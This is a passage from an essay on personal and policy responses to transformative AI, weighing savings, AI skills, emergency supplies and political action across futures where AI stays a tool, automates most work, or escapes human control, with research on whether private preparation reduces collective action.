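| The US and China agree to hold back AI that people can't trust | Marcus | Catastrophes caused by unreliable AI |
| Laws require human oversight of critical decisions | Kulveit and colleagues | Loss of political power |
| Laws forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards | Drago and Laine | Loss of political power |
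| A public fund owns shares in highly automated companies and pays citizens | Drago and Laine | Loss of income and political power |
| Governments tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process | *Position* | Loss of income and political power |

Christiano's proposal is the most urgent. He said of the companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He fears that China could steal a superintelligence while an American company was still developing it, and that the company would then feel unable to slow down, even if it saw its own models going wrong.

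Some measures against one danger could make another worse. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international body that decides when anyone may train or release a powerful model. Drago and Laine object that such a body could end up controlling both technology and the economy, and would rather make the world safe enough to spread AI widely. PauseAI concedes that centralising AI might create a single point of failure. People who expect rogue AI soon will tend to accept the concentration of power, while those who are more afraid of human rulers will not.

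The token tax has a similar problem. It would raise money for people who had lost their jobs, but a government that relied on it for revenue would need its citizens' work even less. *Position* therefore recommends introducing the tax before governments lose their reasons to look after people. That might help, although a later government could keep the tax and cut the payments.

The public seems ready for stricter rules. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Marcus complained in September that the US Senate had not voted on anything substantial in the three and a half years since he testified there.

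Rules that limit AI are also hard to keep. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more these rules cost companies, the harder companies will try to get around them. If only some countries adopted them, the strongest economies might be those whose citizens had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard most limits on AI as stopgaps that need international agreement to work, and write that no one yet has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

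## Choosing personal measures when the future is uncertain

While governments and companies look for such a plan, the bookkeeper must still decide how to use her evenings and savings. Matt Shumer, who thinks AI is about to transform most office work, would have her spend an hour a day on AI. Pavón writes that if that forecast is true, this is "laughably inadequate advice", and that its modesty "quietly undercuts the extremity of his predictions".

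### Why a small step can be worth taking

Pavón is right that an hour a day would not be enough, but a partial measure can still be worth taking if it protects something valuable with little effort. A family whose house is about to flood should spend ten minutes carrying the photo albums upstairs, even though that won't save the carpets or the kitchen.

Someone who gives only modest advice may still sincerely believe the forecast, since they would have only small things to recommend if nothing a private person can do would be adequate. *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI*, one writer's plan for AI that matches or exceeds people in most fields, says there isn't much to do "except wait". Its first item is to stay alive by going to the gym, eating well and avoiding alcohol.

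Pavón's objection succeeds against anyone who claims that the hour a day makes people safe. Someone who claims only that the hour is worth spending has to show that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which depends on what happens in the future.

### An example with three futures

Suppose the bookkeeper sees a 50 percent chance that AI stays a tool that needs a skilled user, a 40 percent chance that it automates most work, and a 10 percent chance that people lose control of it. Skill with AI would be worth 10 to her if AI stays a tool. If AI automates most work, it would be worth 2, because she would earn a little extra before her work disappeared. If people lose control, it would be worth nothing. Whatever happens, learning takes time and money that she values at 2. These numbers are illustrative.

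To find her expected benefit, she multiplies the benefit in each future by its probability and adds the results:

0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.8

After she subtracts the cost, the skill is worth 3.8, so she should learn it. But 5 of the 5.8 points, or 86 percent, come from the future in which AI stays a tool, so her main reason to learn it is that her fears might be wrong.

Other people will put the odds differently:

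| AI stays a tool | Most work is automated | Control is lost | Expected benefit | After the cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 65% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.2 |

If AI automates most work, the benefit of 2 only offsets what she gives up to learn. The decision therefore depends on the other two futures: she gains 8 if AI stays a tool and loses 2 if people lose control. Learning is worthwhile on average if the chance that AI stays a tool is more than a quarter of the chance that people lose control. For example, someone who sees a 40 percent chance of losing control should expect to gain from learning if she sees more than a 10 percent chance of AI staying a tool.

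She could also spend just a few afternoons with a good model. Suppose this cost 0.5 and brought benefits of 5, 1.5 and 0. At her original odds it would be worth 2.6, so the full course would still be better. At the most pessimistic odds in the table, it would be worth about 0.7, while the full course would lose 0.2. Very pessimistic people therefore have a better case for a few afternoons than for an hour a day.

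The chance of losing control stays at 10 percent however much she learns. The calculation shows that the skill is worth learning, but not that it makes her safe.

The sum also treats a point as equally valuable in every future, but $1,000 means more to a bookkeeper who has lost her job than to one with a waiting list of clients. A bookkeeper may therefore sensibly prefer a measure that scores lower on average if it helps her in the futures where she is poor.

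### Measures that suit more than one future

Nobody knows the right odds, so many advisers recommend robust measures, which do reasonably well in every plausible future but may not be the best in any. The next table compares learning AI with two alternatives, again using illustrative numbers after subtracting costs. The last two columns show the average result, first at the bookkeeper's odds and then at odds of 10, 80 and 10 percent.

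| Measure | AI stays a tool | Most work is automated | Control is lost | Average at her odds | Average if automation is likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn AI tools | 8 | 0 | −2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Build up savings | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Quit and retrain as an electrician | −5 | 6 | −8 | −0.9 | 3.5 |

Saving does fairly well on average at both sets of odds, though it is the best choice at neither, so she can choose it without deciding how likely automation is. Retraining is the best choice if automation is likely, but an expensive mistake if it isn't. No measure in the table helps if people lose control of AI, and in that case she can only hope she hasn't wasted much.

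*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* tests a step's robustness by whether it would be worth taking even if nothing transformative happens for fifteen years. It uses this test because the argument that preparation does no harm can justify almost anything. The test prevents expensive panic, but it is too strict as a general rule because it would reject fire insurance for anyone whose house doesn't burn down in those fifteen years.

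Robustness also depends on which futures people consider. *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios* points out that a tornado shelter in the cellar is no use in a flood. Nobody can predict in detail how an AI disaster would affect a particular household, so the post starts with food, water and shelter, which people need in almost any emergency.

Another approach is to keep options open. Jeff Kaufman (2024), in *Personal AI Planning*, suspects his solar panels were a mistake even if they earn a good return, because he can't easily turn them back into money. He might also prefer renting to owning if he didn't already own his home. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* recommends writing a plan now but not acting on it yet, since anyone who cashed in all their savings on a wrong prediction would be in serious trouble.

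Flexibility has drawbacks. A renter can leave town quickly but won't have a paid-off house in 2040. Someone who avoids every long commitment in case AI changes everything may never become very good at anything, which would leave her with fewer options.

People can also plan for the futures in which their choices make a difference. Kaufman expected serious changes within two to five years, yet he saved for retirement and booked dance gigs a year ahead. He reasoned that if AI becomes extremely capable, people will probably end up either rich or dead, and his saving or spending will hardly matter. His personal decisions matter most if AI is only about as important as the internet.

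Ignoring a future in which savings can't help is sensible as long as people consider all their choices. Otherwise, they might overlook a vote, a donation or a job that could make that future less likely. Kaufman, who works on detecting dangerous germs, does plan for powerful AI at work, because it could help someone design a new germ.

### What people who expect powerful AI recommend

People who take these risks seriously say surprisingly little about using AI in their published advice. In 2023, Mowshowitz thought that AGI would very likely wipe out everything of value if people built it reasonably soon, but he also thought it plausible that AI would not transform the world in his lifetime. He built his advice around the sentence "Normal Life is Worth Living". A normal future could still happen, and he thinks people who haven't prepared for one will worry about it. He says that living as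 if there were no tomorrow may be fun for a month, but not for years.

Mowshowitz recalls that employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough. They had better information about the danger than almost anyone, but the war didn't come, and those who reached retirement would have needed the money. Mowshowitz tells readers to keep saving, avoid debts other than a mortgage, stay healthy and have children if they want them. Asked about jobs, he says staying ahead in using AI should help a lot.

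Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, proposed a more active plan. He recommended saving much more in case wages collapse, and getting to know well-informed people who could help with difficult decisions. He also suggested obtaining citizenship of a country likely to control and share AI's wealth, such as the United States or a close ally, and having a safe place to live outside the cities. He advised people with time-sensitive goals, such as promotion or emigration, to pursue those first.

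Todd meant these steps to be useful even if AGI is a long way off. This is convincing for saving and knowing well-informed people, but moving to another country is so expensive and disruptive that it makes sense only for someone who already had good reasons to go.

John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) puts the chance of AGI before 2030 above 50 percent. None of its eleven steps involves using AI tools. Levin advises people to copy irreplaceable photos to offline drives, because a cyberattack could destroy the online copies. Levin also advises them to assume that AI will one day identify them in other people's videos, and to spend time with elderly relatives, who may not live to benefit from better medicine. Other steps are to make more friends, give up motorcycles and become a kinder and more trustworthy person.

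Some of these steps depend heavily on optimistic forecasts. Levin advises against rushing into having children because he expects having a baby in one's 40s to be about as routine in the 2030s as having one in one's 30s is today. If medicine doesn't improve enough, a woman who waits can't regain her earlier fertility, so waiting could cost her the option of having children. Mowshowitz and *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, both favour having children despite the risk from AI.

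The forum post is the most practical of these guides. It argues that preparing won't help if everyone dies and isn't needed if life goes on as usual, so people should prepare for the "messy middle" between these extremes, such as a pandemic or a large cyberattack that AI made possible. The author would spend about a week and a few hundred pounds on this, then go back to helping prevent disasters.

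### Whether to save or spend

The sharpest disagreement is about money. Levin's first recommendation is to take a family trip to Italy now. Levin argues that if AGI goes well, people will be so rich that today's savings will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. For people in their 30s or younger, Levin thinks a dollar is usually better spent today than after 2050.

One reader commenting on the post wanted people to build up capital for when their labour is worth almost nothing. Someone replied that most readers won't have time to save enough to live on for the rest of their lives. For example, if the bookkeeper spends $3,000 a month and saves $500, she needs six years to save one year's expenses. To live off a return of 4 percent a year, she would need $900,000, which would take her 150 years to save without interest.

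The first reader answered that having savings is still better than having none, even if they run out. Savings might matter most in countries without large AI companies to tax, where governments could afford only smaller payments to people without work.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests a compromise. A person estimates the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole economy, will not arrive before she retires, then saves that percentage of what she would normally save. If the bookkeeper would normally save $500 a month and puts the chance at 60 percent, she saves $300.

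This rule is easy to use but doesn't suit everyone. It works best if savings would be useless after transformative AI arrives, but savings could be extremely useful if AI took the bookkeeper's job and the government did little to help. The post makes an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon, which covers many of the people most worried about AI.

Part of the disagreement is about when people will need the money. Levin compares a holiday now with spending after 2050, while Todd worries about the years when wages fall. The bookkeeper could therefore put less into a pension for the 2050s and more into an account she can draw on in 2029. She may also be able to withdraw the pension early, since Mowshowitz says Americans can empty a retirement account within about a week if they pay a 10 percent penalty and the tax.

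But money spent on the trip to Italy can't also go into savings. Levin's argument leaves out a future in which AI does most of the work and its owners keep most of the gains. That possibility is a good reason for someone with an exposed job and little savings to postpone the trip until she has saved a few months' expenses. Levin's advice is better for people with secure incomes, or for a trip that may not be possible later, such as one with an 88-year-old grandmother.

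Savers also have to decide where to keep their money. A computer science student commenting on the retirement post planned to buy shares in companies that would profit from AGI. The shares would probably rise if AI took over programming, so he would have more money when he most needed it. If AI disappointed investors, he would lose money but would be more likely to have a job. However, a general recession could both lower the value of his shares and leave him without a job. Kaufman suspected that the stock market underrated AI, but he hadn't acted on this because he couldn't tell which companies would win.

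Some people also have moral objections to investing in AI. Mowshowitz advises against investing in AI companies that might otherwise run short of money. A commenter on *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* refuses to invest in AI at all and calls raising the risk of extinction for personal gain "massively immoral".

### Which measures address which risks

A measure can be robust and still miss the danger that someone is most afraid of.

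| Measure | What it mainly helps with | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Months or years without pay | Wages never recover and the money runs out |
| Relationships | Finding work, loneliness, local disasters | Friends in the same trade all lose work together |
| A physical trade | Automation of office work | Robots improve, or too many people join the trade |
| Emergency supplies | Short failures of power, payments or deliveries | The disruption lasts for months |
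| Political action | Loss of political power, loss of human control | Too few other people take part |

Relationships help with more kinds of trouble than most other measures do. Levin expects the jobs that take longest to automate to be those that depend on knowing many people and having their trust. *Factors related to earthquake preparedness of households based on social-cognitive theory constructs*, a review of research on disasters, reports that people with wider social networks before a disaster suffer less from it. Friendships are also worth having even if AI turns out to have little effect.

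Moving into a physical trade is riskier. According to Qureshi, Todd thinks people who were already undecided between a trade and college now have a stronger reason to learn a trade. He still recommends office work for students who could get well-paid office jobs. Mowshowitz wouldn't abandon a job yet either, because earlier predictions about which jobs would disappear were wrong. Electricians' pay would also fall if thousands of bookkeepers became electricians at once.

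For emergencies, the forum post recommends food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks. It also suggests buying a reusable respirator (a mask with replaceable filters, roughly £20 to £40) because shops could sell out quickly in a severe pandemic. The mask works only if it fits, so the owner has to learn to check the seal. The remaining recommendations are different passwords for every account, a second login step, automatic updates and backups.

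Preparing for ordinary emergencies involves much the same measures. The *Practical Preparedness Checklist* from the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute at California State University, Fullerton, suggests three to seven days of food, a gallon of water per person per day, some small banknotes and a written list of phone numbers. These are among the most robust measures because a storm or a burst water main could make any of them useful.

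Political action is the only measure in the table that could make a loss of human control less likely. One person's effect on a shared risk is tiny, though it may still matter morally. Some people can have more influence than they expect. Todd told Qureshi that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter, so donations might let it do more. He also said that organisations working on AI risk need accountants, managers and people to run their offices. The bookkeeper might therefore do more to prevent loss of control with her accounting knowledge than with her skill at directing agents.

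### Whether feeling prepared keeps people from acting together

Private preparation could do harm if people who felt safe stopped pressing for public protection. The sociologist Andrew Szasz made this argument in *Shopping Our Way to Safety*, which was reviewed in The New Atlantis' *Shop Till You Drop?*. Szasz describes an "inverted quarantine", in which healthy people try to isolate themselves from a danger all around them, whereas an ordinary quarantine isolates the sick. One of the book's examples is the American panic over nuclear fallout, when families considered building shelters in their gardens. A family that trusts its shelter might care less about treaties that would prevent a war.

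Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of how people responded to the threat of nuclear war. Most Americans did nothing about it, although they expected to die if a war came. Antinuclear activists tended to believe that people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, tended to believe the opposite.

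This fits Szasz's argument, but it doesn't show that building a shelter made anyone give up on politics, because people who already thought war was inevitable had more reason to build one. Fiske's findings suggest that people become politically active when they think about a danger often and believe that citizens can do something about it.

Climate research includes experiments, which can separate cause from effect. Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, randomly assigned 3,895 Americans to learn which personal choices cut carbon emissions most, or to do something unrelated. Willingness to vote for climate-friendly candidates, march or take other collective action fell slightly more among those who learned about personal choices than in the control group, by 1 to 2 points on a 100-point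 scale. The group that learned about personal choices received no information about how well collective action works, which may have made it seem less important.

Other studies find even less displacement. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier experiments and found that encouraging one green habit lowered support for climate policies by about a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is practically nothing. *More green than gray?*, a later analysis covering 26,613 people, found strong evidence that such encouragement doesn't affect people's other environmental behaviour. *Can't Hurt, Might Help* (Lacasse, 2017), a small experiment with 125 people, found that taking up a green habit for three weeks made people more likely to contact their senator about climate change.

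Learning AI to keep one's job, however, is mostly a way of helping oneself, while cutting emissions is meant to help everyone. A closer comparison is adapting to climate change, for example by protecting one's house from floods. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015), in *Hand in Hand*, surveyed people in Britain and Switzerland and found that those willing to prepare for the effects of climate change were usually willing to cut emissions too. The experiments in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015) found no sign that learning about adaptation reduced support for cutting emissions. Learning about adaptation may have made the danger feel more real to some people.

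The earthquake review mentions a similar pattern in New York, where politically active households were more likely to prepare for disasters. They may simply be more energetic or more worried than their neighbours, but this counts against the idea that people who prepare usually withdraw from public life.

Nobody has run such an experiment with AI tools, but the climate results suggest that feeling prepared would have a small effect at most. The time that preparation takes is a more obvious problem. An hour a day is 365 hours a year, and few people with jobs and families have time for both that much AI practice and politics. The forum post's limit of a week leaves far more time for other things.

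### People who can't afford to prepare, and people who decline to use AI

Much of this advice requires spare money. *Factors affecting household disaster preparedness in South Korea* (Kim and Kim, 2022), a survey of 1,243 people, found that occupation and economic status helped predict how well households had prepared. A cleaner who spends her whole wage on rent and food can't save a year's expenses, let alone buy a second home in the country. If she also looks after two children in the evenings, she may not have an hour a day for chatbots, even free ones.

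Some useful measures cost almost nothing. The cleaner can install updates, write down important phone numbers, and agree with her family to confirm any urgent request for money through a second channel. Even people with money often neglect such steps. *Association of US Households' Disaster Preparedness With Socioeconomic Characteristics, Composition, and Region* (Zamboni and Martin, 2020), a study of 16,725 American households, found that they were more likely to have recommended supplies than to have taken recommended actions.

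No free precaution can replace a lost wage, though. Unemployment benefits and retraining grants would protect people who can't save far better than advice to save more. These people stand to gain particularly from political action, but they often have the least time for it.

Other people could afford an AI subscription but don't want one. They may object to funding the companies, want to keep practising their own craft, or have promised clients not to share their files. How much they lose by refusing depends heavily on the job. In the three-futures example, the bookkeeper would give up 3.8 points, and an engineer whose employer requires AI could lose much more. But people can still save money, store water, make friends and write to a politician without a chatbot.

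Some people lose nothing overall by refusing. A retired teacher with a secure pension has no job to protect, so AI skills might be worth only 2 to her if AI stays a tool, and nothing otherwise. At the bookkeeper's odds, she would give up 2 for an expected benefit of 1. She might still enjoy using AI to plan her garden, but it would not be reckless to spend the hour outside instead.
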